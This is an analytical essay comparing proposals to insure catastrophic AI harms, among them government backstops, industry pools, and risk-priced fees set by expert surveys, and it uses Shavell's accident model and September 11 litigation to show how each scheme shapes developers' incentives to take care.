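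Trout prefers this arrangement to reinsurance because the developer pays the fee directly rather than through an insurer. He also wants a better pricing method than the one the government used for nuclear plants. The government multiplied each plant's maximum power output by a fixed rate, so operators could not lower their fees by running their plants more safely.

Under Trout's plan, a government agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do, and regularly surveyed experts would estimate how likely it was. If a disaster would cost $100 billion and the experts put the chance that a particular training run leads to it at 0.1 per cent, the expected loss is $100 million. A fee equal to the expected loss would fall to $50 million if the developer halved the risk and the experts believed it had.

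The experts would include the developers, who know most about their own models but have an obvious reason to understate the danger. Trout hopes to get honest answers with the Bayesian Truth Serum, a survey method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. It works like this:

1. Each expert estimates the chance of a particular disaster by choosing one of three answers: below 0.1 per cent, between 0.1 and 1 per cent, or above 1 per cent.
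2. Each expert also predicts what share of the others will choose each answer.
3. The organisers compare the predictions with the results. Suppose 30 per cent of experts choose "above 1 per cent", although the panel's average prediction was 20 per cent. That answer is surprisingly common, so the experts who gave it earn a bonus.
4. Suppose also that 40 per cent choose "below 0.1 per cent", against an average prediction of 55 per cent. That answer is surprisingly rare, so the experts who gave it earn less.

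The method relies on people's tendency to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who privately believes the danger is high will usually expect more experts to share her view than the rest of the panel predicts. She therefore sees her honest answer as the one most likely to be more common than the panel predicted. This holds only if she also expects most of the others to answer honestly.

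A developer would not give answers that raise its own fee by millions just to earn a bonus of a few thousand dollars. Trout suggests making the bonus much larger, or having the government leave out a developer's answers when it calculates that developer's fee. He would also fill most of the panel with independent experts, fine developers for colluding, and reward people who report collusion.

Leaving out a developer's own answers removes its reason to understate the risk but gives it a reason to exaggerate its competitors' risks. A large majority of independent respondents would limit the damage. A harder problem is that the method rewards sincere opinions, which may be wrong. If the expert panel shares a mistaken view of AI, it will produce the wrong fee, and with no past disasters to check the fee against, nobody would find out for a long time. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more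 testing.

The fee could also repeat the fault that Trout finds in the nuclear fee. He recommends basing it on computing power, adjusted for improvements in algorithms, and his sample survey question is about "an AI trained on compute x". If the survey covers only that, two developers using the same computing power will pay the same fee, even if one tests its models far more carefully. The survey would have to cover individual developers and their safeguards for the fee to reward that care.

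Trout would return the money to the industry by matching what developers give to safety research. Under his preferred formula, known as quadratic financing, a project gets more public money when more developers contribute. If four developers give a project $1 million each, the government raises the total to $16 million, but if one developer gives $4 million alone, the government adds nothing. The formula therefore favours research that several developers find useful and that each would otherwise leave to the others. The programme would have an expiry date, or rules that gradually shift responsibility back to the developers.

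### Schemes that put private money first

The other proposals place private insurance, the AI industry's money, or both ahead of public money.

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, April 2025) proposes three tiers of coverage for AI losses. Developers of the most advanced models would have to buy private liability insurance. An industry-run risk pool would absorb recurring losses that fall short of a catastrophe, and the federal government would reinsure extreme losses. Stetler offers this as an alternative to rigid regulation or licensing, with eligibility rules that officials could adapt as the technology changes.

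Stetler's industry pool serves a different purpose from the second layer of Price-Anderson, which pays only after a very large accident. Private insurers are best at covering recurring, moderate losses. Trout and colleagues say a healthy private market "absolutely can and should handle" everyday AI failures such as leaked data and improper refunds. An industry pool seems more useful above the private policies, where it would raise the level of losses at which taxpayers start paying.

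In a July 2026 report, Trout and colleagues suggest that frontier developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, so that each would help cover the others' catastrophes. The nuclear industry has a mutual of this kind. Investors could also take on some of the risk by buying catastrophe bonds, which pay a high return but lose value if a specified disaster happens. The government would cover losses above these private layers. In return, it could demand security measures, disclosure or premiums. It could also give insurers summary results from classified tests of dangerous capabilities, which no private evaluator could produce.

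The report's diagram of this tower is only illustrative. CSIS reads it as showing roughly $500 million of private cover, followed by an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars.

Friedman's idea of shared residual liability leaves the government out. Trout and colleagues describe the general principle that if a catastrophe would bankrupt the developer chiefly responsible, the rest of the industry pays the remaining damages. Developers would have a reason to police each other, since one company's recklessness could cost all of them money. But the industry can't pay more than its combined wealth, and a disaster that destroyed confidence in AI could sharply reduce the value of every developer just when the damages were due.

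CSIS recommends preparing a federal backstop now but putting it into effect in stages. The government would first build a database of AI incidents, and state regulators would map which losses insurers now exclude. Congress could then set the size of the federal layer, which would sit above private insurance and an industry-funded pool. Even if private insurers could handle ordinary claims, as Abraham and Sharkey expect, an enormous loss could still reach the federal layer, so the backstop would have an expected cost every year before such a loss occurred. CSIS is therefore too optimistic in saying that, if Abraham and Sharkey are right, nobody would ever claim on the backstop and it would cost nothing.

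CSIS also does not settle whose insurance the public money would support. Early in its paper it calls for a TRIA-style backstop, but in its detailed recommendation it prefers the Price-Anderson model and refers to insurers and developers keeping a stake in preventing losses. If the federal backstop supported the policies of businesses that use AI, the scheme would be much closer to terrorism insurance than the nuclear comparison implies.

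### Who wrote the proposals

Some of the people behind these proposals would gain from them. Trout, the corresponding author of the July 2026 report, works at AIUC, which sells AI insurance. A layer of private insurance beneath the government's would give AIUC more to sell. His 36 co-authors include employees of the insurers QBE and Generali and of the broker Aon, as well as researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, which would receive the protection. The report notes that its contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it. Trout wrote his 2024 proposal as an independent researcher, and it would bypass private insurers, so it seems unlikely that he meant it to create business for them.

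Fathom, a non-profit, funded the CSIS paper and developed one of its recommendations, that governments license private bodies to check AI systems against safety standards. A Fathom employee also contributed to the AIUC-led report, from which CSIS takes its sketch of the layers. These ties don't make the arguments wrong, but they make the agreement between the two papers weaker evidence than agreement between independent papers would be.

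### An exercise without any cover

Carpenter and colleagues also draw on terrorism insurance. They propose an AI version of TRIA's annual loss-estimation exercise, which would not be a backstop because it would neither insure developers nor commit the government to any payment.

The exercise could still help to design a backstop. At least 90 per cent of the relevant insurers respond to the terrorism version. An AI version could show, for instance, that one faulty model would cause $60 billion of insured losses. CSIS's database would contain mainly incidents that have already happened, and even many small ones, such as wrong refunds, would be of little use in estimating the size of a catastrophe.

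Carpenter and colleagues concede that AI catastrophes might be far larger than most terrorist attacks, perhaps global, and that one could set off others. But they argue that nobody can judge whether the exercise would work until someone tries it, and that insurers already know how to estimate the damage from a cyberattack or a biological weapon, whether or not AI played a part. Another limit is that the exercise estimates the size of a loss but not its likelihood. A government needs both to set a fee, and it would have to get the likelihood from something like Trout's survey.

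### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Insured party | Trigger | Retention before public money | Pricing | Public layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trout | Developers above a computing threshold | Disasters that private insurers cannot cover | None set | Fee per training run, from expert estimates of risk | Government indemnifies the developer |
| Stetler | Frontier developers | Extreme losses | Compulsory private policy and an industry pool | Private premiums, with eligibility rules | Federal reinsurance |
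| Friedman's residual liability | No policyholder; other developers owe the unpaid damages | Damages that would bankrupt the developer chiefly liable | Not applicable | Charge after the disaster | None |
| Trout and colleagues | Frontier developers | AI catastrophe, not yet defined | Private insurers, an industry mutual and possibly catastrophe bonds | Private premiums, possibly a payment to the government | Losses above the private layers |
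| CSIS | Unsettled: developers, or insurers of businesses that use AI | Officially certified failure of a widely used model, above a set loss | Private cover, then an industry-funded pool | Industry assessments; no federal fee set | Losses above the industry pool, introduced in stages |

These schemes would have very different consequences for the developer that caused the $100 billion factory disaster. That developer has $20 billion in assets. Suppose the AI industry consists of it and four others of the same size, and that the factories can sue for their full losses.

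Under Trout's plan, the company has paid its fee in advance, say $100 million for the training run, and the government covers the damages.

Under a layered scheme with $500 million of private cover and a $25 billion industry pool, each developer contributes $5 billion if they split the pool equally. The government pays the remaining $74.5 billion. The company that caused the disaster pays no more than its competitors and keeps $15 billion.

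Residual liability is much harsher. If private insurers pay $10 billion, the company loses all $20 billion of its assets, and the other four developers owe $17.5 billion each.

The layered schemes could charge the responsible company more, for instance by making it pay a larger share of the pool. The proposals do not specify whether they would, though this determines how much the company loses by being careless.

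### Deciding that a catastrophe has happened

Every scheme needs a rule for when the largest payments begin. The rule is fairly simple under Price-Anderson because a nuclear accident happens at a known plant. Suppose instead that factory machines run by an AI model fail over three weeks, some because of a defect in the model and others because a foreign intelligence service found the defect and exploited it. Lawyers could argue over whether this was one event or several, and whether it was a model failure, a cyberattack or an act of war.

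CSIS cites the drug company Merck's dispute with its insurers as a warning. The NotPetya cyberattack damaged Merck's systems in 2017, and the insurers refused to pay because their policies excluded acts of war. They settled the dispute, over roughly $1.4 billion, in January 2024, one day before the New Jersey Supreme Court was due to hear it. CSIS therefore wants Congress to define the kind of model failure that qualifies, set a minimum total loss, and name the official who certifies the event. A liability scheme must also settle which developer is responsible, which may be unclear if a factory used one company's model inside another company's software.

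## How each kind of cover changes the incentive to take care

When an AI developer makes a disaster less likely, most of the benefit goes to other people. The developer pays for the precaution, and its own reward depends on how much it would owe after a disaster and whether the precaution lowers its insurance premium. Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School did much to develop the economic model used to work out the size of this reward.

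### The accident model

The model describes one developer that could cause a disaster and a group of potential victims. It uses four symbols:

- x is what the developer spends on safety in a year.
- y is what the potential victims spend in a year to protect themselves.
- p(x,y) is the yearly chance of a disaster. It depends on both kinds of spending and falls when either one rises.
- L is the loss if the disaster happens.

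The chance multiplied by the loss is the expected loss. Adding the cost of precautions gives the total yearly cost of the danger:

x + y + p(x,y)L

Society does best when this total is as low as possible, which usually still leaves some accidents. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, gives the example of an accident that would cause a loss of 100. Without any care, it has a 15 per cent chance of happening, so the total is 15. Moderate care costs 3 and lowers the chance to 10 per cent, for a total of 13. High care costs 6 but lowers the chance only to 8 per cent, so the total rises to 14. Moderate care is therefore best, even though high care would prevent more accidents. In general, another dollar of care is worthwhile if it reduces the expected loss by more than a dollar.

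In the factory example, suppose better testing costs $300 million a year and halves the developer's yearly chance of causing a $100 billion loss, from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The expected yearly loss falls from $1 billion to $500 million, so society saves $500 million by spending $300 million.

### What the programme saves the developer

The developer compares the same $300 million with its own saving. We assume for now that it must pay for any disaster it causes, even if it was not careless (strict liability), and that it cares only about average costs. Premiums equal the insurer's expected payments, with no charge for expenses or profit.

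| Developer's position | How the programme saves it money | Yearly saving | Does it run the programme? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninsured and able to pay the whole loss | 0.5% of $100 billion | $500 million | Yes |
| Uninsured, with $40 billion in assets | 0.5% of $40 billion | $200 million | No |
| Insured at a flat fee, with a $5 billion retention | 0.5% of $5 billion | $25 million | No |
| Insured in full at a risk-priced premium | Premium falls from $1 billion to $500 million | $500 million | Yes |
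| Victims have their own insurance, and nobody can recover from the developer | No saving | Zero | No |

The zero in the last row is most accurate for victims who never dealt with the developer. Customers can reward safety through the market, as Trout points out in his 2025 article. If a factory's insurer charges less when the factory uses safer software, the factory will pay more for that software. But this works only if the insurer can tell which software is safer. Trout cites Jon Hanson and Kyle Logue, who found that consumers' own insurance against product accidents probably makes the accidents more harmful overall.

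A developer with flat-fee insurance has less reason to be careful than one with no insurance. This worry is old. Shavell, in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (2000), quotes the French legal scholar André Tunc, who wrote that people in the early nineteenth century would have thought liability insurance immoral. The Soviet Union banned liability insurance completely.

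Shavell thinks a ban on liability insurance is a mistake when the law makes companies pay for all the harm they do and they have the money to pay. Such a company has a reason to buy only partial cover, which keeps it careful even if the insurer can't see what it does. In his example, a company can spend $1,000 to lower its chance of a $100,000 liability from 10 per cent to 7 per cent. With full cover it wouldn't take the precaution, so the insurer would charge $10,000. With $60,000 of cover, the company bears the other $40,000 itself, so the precaution saves it 3 per cent of that on average, or $1,200, which is more than the $1,000 it spends. The insurer can work out that the company will take the precaution, so it charges 7 per cent of $60,000, or $4,200.

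The developer with $40 billion can't copy this arrangement. The safety programme would pay for itself only if the retention were at least $60 billion, because 0.5 per cent of $60 billion is $300 million.

### Developers that could not pay

Shavell's 1986 paper on the judgment-proof problem shows that the legal rule can affect a company's incentive to take care as much as the company's size does. Under a negligence rule, a developer owes damages only if it took less care than the court requires. Suppose the court requires the safety programme. If the developer skips the programme, it has a 1 per cent chance of losing its $40 billion, an expected cost of $400 million. If it runs the programme, it spends $300 million and owes nothing even if the disaster happens. It therefore runs the programme, which it would not do under strict liability.

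A developer needs at least $60 billion at stake before it runs the programme under strict liability, but only $30 billion under negligence. Shavell explains that proper care removes liability entirely under negligence but only makes it less likely under strict liability.

The negligence rule has two large drawbacks here. A court has to know what a good AI safety programme looks like, perhaps before the industry does, and victims of a careful developer receive nothing from the developer, so they need their own insurance.

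A developer may also escape liability because nobody can prove that its model caused the harm, or because victims don't sue. If it would be held liable for only half of the disasters it causes, the programme saves even a very rich developer just $250 million. Liability insurance doesn't fix this, because the insurer pays only when its client is liable. Even a perfectly risk-priced premium would fall by only $250 million. But cover might make lawsuits more common. The research memo *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* argues that more suits become worth bringing when an insurer is visibly able to pay.

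The largest AI developers may not be judgment-proof in practice. Trout finds little evidence that they are, and thinks competition, overconfidence and the cost of safety research distort their choices more. He cites a 2017 model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which the owners of a bankrupt company lose its future profits as well as its current assets. If the developer's owners expected future profits worth another $30 billion, they would have $70 billion at stake. The programme would then save them $350 million, so they would pay for it.

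That argument depends on the size of the disaster and the company's finances. Owners with $70 billion at stake still bear only 7 per cent of a $1 trillion loss. Evans and Gilpatric also find that a company takes even less care than the judgment-proof model predicts if it is more likely to fail from poor profits than from a lawsuit, because safety spending makes that first kind of failure more likely.

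A small effect works in the other direction. If a disaster bankrupts the developer, its owners would have lost the money spent on safety anyway, so safety effectively costs them slightly less than its full price. With a 0.5 per cent chance of disaster, the $300 million programme effectively costs them $298.5 million, a difference too small to change the result.

Without the programme, the fair premium for full cover would be $1 billion a year, while a developer with $40 billion in assets expects to lose only $400 million a year if it stays uninsured. Shavell proves that a company in this position will buy no cover if it cares only about its average loss. A company that dislikes risk will buy some, but only if its assets are above a certain level.

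Governments can make the cover compulsory, as Trout and Stetler both propose for AI. In Shavell's model, compulsory full cover leads to the right amount of care if insurers can observe care, and to no care if they can't. His example is an electric utility worth $200 million that must buy a $1 billion policy for its nuclear plant. If extra inspections and better training wouldn't change its premium, the utility may skip them. Without the policy, it would have some reason to take care, because it could lose its own $200 million in an accident.

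### How much the premium must respond

Most real policies combine a retention with a premium that reflects only some of the policyholder's precautions. The model can show how much of each is enough to preserve the incentive to take care.

R is the retention, Δp is the fall in the yearly chance of disaster (0.5 percentage points here), and r is the share of the true change in risk that the premium reflects. The developer pays a flat fee if r is 0 and a fully risk-priced premium if r is 1.

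The programme saves the developer money in two ways:

1. The developer pays R in every disaster, so making disasters less likely saves it Δp × R.
2. The insurer pays the rest of the loss, L − R, so its expected payments fall by Δp × (L − R). The premium falls by the share r of that amount.

The developer runs the programme if the two savings together at least cover its cost:

Δp[R + r(L − R)] ≥ cost

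With a $5 billion retention, the developer saves $25 million on the losses it retains, so the premium has to fall by the other $275 million. The insurer's expected payments fall by $475 million, so the premium must reflect at least 275/475 of that change, which means r must be at least about 0.58.

A larger retention lowers the required r. It is 0.5 with $20 billion retained, and still one-third if the developer puts all of its $40 billion at risk. The research memo recommends that the developer also pay 10 to 20 per cent of the loss above its retention. A 20 per cent share adds $19 billion to the $5 billion retention and lowers the required r from 0.58 to 0.47.

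The size of a flat fee doesn't affect how much care a developer takes. Trout separates the level of a premium from its slope, which is how much the premium changes with the policyholder's care. An insurer could charge every developer too much or too little and still reward care correctly, as long as the slope was right.

A backstop makes it harder to tie premiums to risk, because the state covers the largest layer. Suppose the developer bears the first $5 billion of the loss, private insurers cover the next $10 billion, and the state covers the remaining $85 billion for a flat fee. Even if the private insurers priced their layer perfectly, the safety programme would save the developer only 0.5 per cent of $15 billion, or $75 million. For the programme to pay for itself, the state's fee would have to reflect at least 53 per cent of the change in the state's own risk.

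The private insurers would also have little reason to investigate. The programme reduces their expected payments by $50 million a year and the state's by $425 million. An insurer will weigh the cost of audits against only the $50 million. It is therefore optimistic to expect private insurance beneath a large, flat-priced public layer to discipline developers.

An insurer or a government can instead require the programme as a condition of cover and check after a disaster whether the developer ran it. Shavell notes that this can work even if the insurer can't observe care beforehand. If the developer skips the programme and the insurer would therefore refuse to pay, the developer's expected loss is 1 per cent of its $40 billion, or $400 million. If it complies, it spends $300 million on the programme and expects to pay $25 million towards its retention, a total of $75 million less.

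But if the insurer carries out this threat, victims with $100 billion of losses must share the developer's $40 billion. The threat might work well for ordinary claims, but after a catastrophe, a government that had promised to back the policy would find it very hard to leave the victims unpaid because of something the developer did.

### How much an underwriter can see

An underwriter, who decides whom an insurer covers and at what price, would have to detect more than half of the programme's effect. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* gives reasons to doubt that this would happen soon. Models change quickly, there is little data on past losses, and outsiders can't easily judge how well a developer tests its models or whether it could withdraw a faulty one. Underwriters in this position rely on revenue, industry, policy size and a basic checklist.

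Suppose an insurer puts two developers, each with $95 billion of cover, in the same category. One runs the safety programme and has a true yearly risk of 0.5 per cent. The other doesn't, and its risk is 1 per cent. Both pay the average, about $712 million a year, so the careful developer overpays by about $237 million and the careless one underpays by the same amount. The insurer collects the right total, but r is zero.

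A record without disasters would hardly help the underwriter tell the two developers apart. The developer with a 1 per cent yearly risk of disaster has about a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without one, compared with 95 per cent for its safer competitor. Car insurers can learn from a driver's claims because drivers have small accidents fairly often. AI insurers could learn something from small failures too, but only if those failures have causes similar to those of catastrophes.

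An audit would be more useful, and the model gives a rough idea of how accurate it must be. Suppose a developer that passes the audit gets a discount of $475 million. If the auditor is right 79 per cent of the time, a developer that runs the programme gets the discount 79 per cent of the time, and one that only claims to run it gets the discount 21 per cent of the time. The difference of 58 points is just enough to make the programme worthwhile. Competing insurers would probably offer a smaller discount, because some of the developers that passed would be careless. If half of all developers ran the programme, the other half only claimed to, and insurers based premiums on the average risk among those that passed and among those that failed, the auditor would have to be right about 88 per cent of the time.

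This is demanding, though perhaps not impossible. Shavell expects insurers to manage better when care means installing a device than when it means behaving well. A $300 million programme needs staff, computers and records, which an auditor can inspect. It is much harder to see whether the testing finds the dangerous faults. Developers would also have a reason to spend on controls that look good in an audit, and the memo warns that these may do less to reduce the danger. It suggests having independent testers repeat a sample of each developer's safety tests and requiring all developers to report the same safety information, with the requirements updated yearly.

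Premiums have a practical advantage over the threat of a lawsuit because they affect managers sooner. A manager who stays in a job for five years has only about a 5 per cent chance of being there when a disaster with a 1 per cent yearly risk happens, but a lower premium shows up in next year's accounts. Trout argues that insurance can correct short-sighted management by bringing distant costs forward. A risk-priced premium may therefore work better on real companies than the model suggests, though insurers have short-term pressures too.

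### Victims' precautions

The same calculation applies to y, the amount victims spend to protect themselves. Suppose the disaster would cost a port operator $600 million. For $2 million a year, the operator could keep ready a manual control system that would prevent half of this loss. If the chance of disaster is 1 per cent a year, the system reduces the expected loss by $3 million a year, so an uninsured operator would pay for it.

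Now the port buys a policy at a flat premium that leaves it to bear 10 per cent of any loss. The manual system then saves the port only $300,000, so the port drops it. The port would keep the system if its premium reflected about 63 per cent of the change in risk. That is slightly more than the developer's premium had to reflect, but the port's insurer can assess the risk more easily, because an inspector can ask the staff to switch to manual control and watch what happens.

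Full compensation from a court has the same effect as full insurance. If the port can recover all $600 million from the developer, the manual system saves it nothing, so it has even less reason to pay for the system than it had under the policy. Courts can correct this by reducing damages when the victim was careless too. If the court refuses to award the $300 million that the system would have prevented, the port again saves $3 million a year by keeping the system.

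A liability backstop can therefore make victims less careful, just as a first-party scheme can, because it makes damages more certain. If the developer has $40 billion and no insurance, victims recover 40 per cent of their losses, and the manual system is still worth $1.8 million a year to the port. Once the state guarantees the damages in full, the system is worth nothing to the port, unless the court takes the port's carelessness into account.

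Precautions on one side can also substitute for precautions on the other. If the developer runs its safety programme, the chance of disaster falls to 0.5 per cent, and the manual system saves only $1.5 million of expected loss, so it is no longer worth its $2 million cost. A first-party scheme that leaves the developer with nothing to pay can result in neither side taking precautions. The developer skips its programme, which makes the manual system worth having, but the port drops the manual system because it is insured.

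Both calculations assume that a precaution removes danger, unlike barriers that only send a terrorist to another target.

### Care and activity

A company can reduce risk by being more careful or by doing less of the risky thing. Economists call these its level of care and its level of activity. Shavell gives the example of a driver, whose care is paying attention to the road and whose activity is the number of miles driven. An AI developer takes care by testing a model before release, and its activity includes how many models it trains and how many factories it lets run them.

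Flat fees don't give developers an incentive to take care, but they can correct how much of a risky activity developers undertake. Suppose selling the software to factories is worth $600 million a year, all of which the developer collects. Without the safety programme, the sales create $1 billion of expected losses. With it, they create $500 million of expected losses and the programme costs $300 million, for a total of $800 million. Both totals exceed $600 million, so society would be better off without the sales in either case.

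An uninsured developer with $40 billion expects to pay only $400 million a year for disasters, so it makes the sales. If it had to buy cover with a $5 billion retention at an accurate flat fee, it would pay $950 million for the cover and expect to pay another $50 million in losses. The sales would then lose money, so it would stop selling. If the government charged only $400 million for the same cover, the developer would keep selling.

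A flat yearly fee affects only the choice between selling the software and not selling it. To influence how many factories the developer supplies, the fee has to rise by about $100,000 for each of the 10,000 factories. Shavell thinks insurers can usually observe activity more easily than care, since they can count miles driven or gallons of oil shipped. Factories are also easy to count. The old nuclear fee, based on a plant's power output, was a charge on activity. So is the fee Trout proposes for each training run, if it depends only on computing power.

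The negligence rule does a poor job of limiting harmful sales. A developer that runs the programme spends $300 million, owes no damages, and keeps $300 million of the $600 million from its sales. It has no reason to stop selling, although the sales cost society $200 million more than they are worth.

### Bailouts without a scheme

Even without a backstop, a developer with $40 billion could not pay for harm beyond that amount, and it may not even expect to lose the $40 billion. People often overlook this when they judge a backstop by comparing it with a world in which the developer pays for all the harm it does.

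Charity hazard is the weaker incentive to take care that comes from expecting a rescue. A developer's belief that the government will step in is enough to create it, even without a law or premium. Suppose the developer sees an even chance that the government would rescue it after a disaster and leave its owners' money intact. Its expected stake falls from $40 billion to $20 billion, and the safety programme saves it only $100 million. Trout connects this problem with the 2008 financial crisis, when governments rescued banks they considered too big to fail.

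If the government repairs the factories and the port but doesn't rescue the developer from bankruptcy, the developer's owners still lose everything. But the victims have less reason to protect themselves. If the port expects public relief to cover half its losses, its manual system saves it only $1.5 million, so it drops the system even though it has bought no insurance.

In Trout's view, the most interesting reason for a government scheme when companies are judgment-proof is that it could reduce charity hazard. According to his 2025 article, concern about this hazard led the United States to phase out the government's indemnity for nuclear operators and make the industry share more of the risk.

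A liability policy with a $5 billion retention makes the developer more careful than it would otherwise be only if the premium reflects enough of any change in risk. The table shows the minimum share the premium must reflect (the required slope), which depends heavily on what would happen without the scheme.

| Without the scheme, the developer's owners expect to lose | Yearly saving from the programme without the scheme | Value of r at which the policy matches it |
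|---|---|---|
| $20 billion, because of a possible rescue | $100 million | 0.16 |
| $40 billion in assets | $200 million | 0.37 |
| $70 billion, including future profits | $350 million | 0.68 |
| The full $100 billion | $500 million | 1 |

A premium that reflects a quarter of the change in risk would give a developer much less reason to take care than perfect liability would, but more than it has when it expects a rescue. The premium would still be too weak to make that developer run this programme, which requires a share of 0.58. Insurance priced this way would weaken the incentive for a developer whose owners fear losing $70 billion, because the policy would protect them from that loss and the premium would give them too little reason to prevent it.

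Much therefore depends on whether the developer expects to be rescued. This is hard to find out, because no developer has caused a disaster on this scale and a company that expected a bailout would be unwise to say so. A government might also strengthen that expectation by creating a scheme. If it promises to pay for losses up to $100 billion, investors may conclude that it would pay for larger ones too.

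Shavell suggests that if underwriters can't observe care well enough, it may be best to require victims, rather than the company that injures them, to carry more insurance. In the example, this would compensate victims without reducing the $40 billion that the developer stands to lose. The developer would keep its $200 million incentive to be careful, compared with $25 million under a flat-fee liability policy, but only if someone could still make it pay after the victims' insurers had settled the claims.

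## When the bill passes from the victim's insurer to the risk creator

When a victim's first-party insurer pays for a loss, it can sue whoever caused that loss, a right called subrogation. A careless AI developer may therefore still have to pay. But the lawsuit can fail in many ways, and each of them weakens the developer's reason to be careful.

### How an insurer takes over a claim

Consider one of the 10,000 factories, which lost $10 million when faulty AI software wrecked its machines.

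1. The factory claims on its own policy. It bears the first $100,000 and its insurer pays the other $9.9 million, without anyone having to show who was at fault.
2. By paying, the insurer acquires the factory's right to sue, up to the $9.9 million.
3. The insurer demands that sum from the AI company and sues if the company refuses. It often sues in the factory's name, but its own lawyers run the case.
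4. The factory can add its own $100,000 to the claim. If there is too little money for both, many US states let the factory recover its full loss before the insurer keeps anything, unless the policy sets a different order.

If the insurer's claim succeeds in full, the AI company pays $10 million, the same amount it would have paid if the factory had been uninsured and had sued it directly. The company therefore has the same reason to test its software. It may have a stronger one, because few factories would spend years suing a large AI company over one breakdown, while an insurer that has paid 500 factories can spend $20 million investigating the software, or $40,000 per factory.

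However, the insurer gets no better claim than the factory had, so any defence that would have worked against the factory also works against its insurer.

### What can defeat the claim

The AI company may have had no legal duty to protect this victim. A software company probably owes a duty of care to a factory that installs its product, but it is less clear whether it owes one to a town fifty miles away that loses power when the factory's machines overload the grid.

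If a hacker used the company's model to attack the factory, the company would argue that the hacker caused the damage. Courts often accept this argument, unless the defendant should have foreseen the crime and guarded against it.

Courts generally refuse to award damages for negligence to a victim that lost only money, such as a business whose income fell but whose property and people were unharmed. In 2015 a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes, and local businesses sued the gas company over the customers they lost. The California Supreme Court rejected their claims in 2019. Courts worry that without this rule, one accident could lead to claims from an endless chain of suppliers, customers and customers' customers. The rule has exceptions, and legislatures can override it.

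*Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (Geistfeld, 2026) reports that many legal scholars have concluded that AI decision-making is so opaque that victims will ordinarily be unable to prove negligence or a defect. That is an argument for strict liability, though Geistfeld doubts it is worth its cost to the people it would protect. Under strict liability, the factory's insurer would not have to prove carelessness, but it would still have to prove that the software wrecked the machines, rather than a worn bearing or an operator's mistake.

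A contract can limit how much an insurer recovers on a valid claim. If the factory paid $100,000 a year for the software on terms like OpenAI's, which cap liability at a year's fees, the insurer that paid $9.9 million can recover about 1 per cent of it. If the factory recovers its own $100,000 loss first, the insurer gets nothing. CSIS describes such caps as pushing risk from AI vendors to the businesses that deploy AI, and from those businesses to consumers.

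The factory may also have signed the claim away entirely. Parties to leases and building contracts often agree that each will rely on its own insurance and that neither side's insurer will sue the other party. An AI vendor with enough bargaining power could ask for the same waiver. Insurers commonly accept waivers signed before a loss, but a policyholder that releases the wrongdoer afterwards without its insurer's consent may lose its cover.

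Finally, the defendant may not have the money. An AI company with $20 billion can't repay $100 billion, however strong the case against it.

These obstacles compound. If an insurer must clear three of them, with an independent 70 per cent chance at each, it wins about 34 per cent of the time, so its $9.9 million claim is worth roughly $3.4 million before legal costs. The developer's incentive shrinks in the same proportion. If victims' insurers recover only 34 per cent on average, the $300 million safety programme saves the developer about $170 million a year instead of $500 million, so the developer won't run it.

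### Losses that a liability backstop leaves out

A backstop for a developer's liability depends on the same legal questions, because it pays only if the developer is liable or agrees to settle. If a lawsuit fails, the victim bears the loss unless they have first-party cover, in which case their insurer and its reinsurers bear it.

Suppose a flawed AI model shuts down a bank's payment system for six days, and a bakery that relies on the bank loses $2,000 of income a day. An ordinary business-interruption policy won't pay, because nothing in the bakery is broken, but some cyber policies cover income lost when a supplier's computers fail. With a one-day waiting period, such a policy would pay the bakery $10,000 for the remaining five days.

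The bakery would probably get nothing from suing the AI company, because it has lost only money and has no contract with the company. If a million small businesses had the same loss, together they would lose $12 billion. A liability backstop might pay none of that loss, even if Congress had set the public layer at $500 billion.

| Loss | Victim's own insurance | Developer's liability insurance |
|---|---|---|
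| A careless software update wrecks a factory's machines | Pays | Pays if the factory proves fault and causation, up to any contractual cap |
| A fault that no reasonable test would have found wrecks the machines | Pays | Pays nothing under a negligence rule |
| A bakery loses sales because its bank's AI system fails | Pays if the policy covers failures at suppliers | Probably pays nothing |
| A criminal uses the model to wreck the machines | Pays unless the policy excludes the attack | Pays only if the developer should have guarded against the crime |
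| A careless update wrecks the machines of an uninsured factory | No policy to claim on | Pays if the factory proves fault and causation |

Under TRIA, a property insurer can claim for a certified attack without any finding that an airline, a landlord or anyone else was at fault. A first-party backstop for AI could work similarly, with an official certifying that a widely used model had failed. Repairs could then go ahead even if it took years to settle who was to blame.

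The last row of the table gives the best argument for liability cover. A first-party backstop pays nothing to victims who never bought a policy, and there can be many of them after a disaster. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, uninsured and underinsured businesses claimed about $6 billion from the aviation industry.

### The airlines and September 11

The lawsuits over the September 11 attacks are the largest test of whether victims' insurers can recover their payouts from companies that failed to prevent a catastrophe. *The September 11, 2001 Terrorist Attack and Litigation Aftermath* (Barry and Kwarta, 2019), written by two lawyers who represented American Airlines, gives the fullest account. Plaintiffs accused the airlines and their security contractors of letting the hijackers board, and Boeing of failing to fit hardened cockpit doors.

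Within eleven days of the September 11 attacks, Congress passed the Air Transportation Safety and System Stabilization Act, which sent every claim to one federal court in New York. The Act also capped each aviation defendant's liability at the amount of its liability insurance, so claimants couldn't collect from an airline's planes or cash.

The same law created the September 11 Victim Compensation Fund, which the government financed entirely. Injured people and the families of the dead could apply without proving that anyone was careless. In return, they gave up the right to sue anyone except the terrorists and their supporters. The fund's administrator, Kenneth Feinberg, calculated lost income from the victim's age, earnings and family, but presumed no annual income above $231,000. He also had to deduct life insurance payouts, so a family whose breadwinner had bought a larger policy received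 less public money.

About 98.5 per cent of eligible claimants chose the fund. It made 5,560 awards worth about $7.05 billion, an average of nearly $1.3 million, and only 96 wrongful-death plaintiffs remained in court. The fund compensated most families far faster than the courts could have, but it replaced most of the claims the airlines would have faced over deaths and injuries.

The fund did not pay for buildings. The developer Larry Silverstein's companies had won a 99-year lease of the World Trade Center in April 2001, for $2.8 billion, and had insured it for $3.5 billion "per occurrence". The insurers agreed that the loss exceeded $3.5 billion but disputed whether two planes made one occurrence or two. The courts found one occurrence under some insurers' forms, and a jury found two for the other insurers. The appeals lasted until 2006, and the leaseholders eventually received $4.1 billion,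 which shows that first-party insurance can be slow to pay even when nobody has to prove fault.

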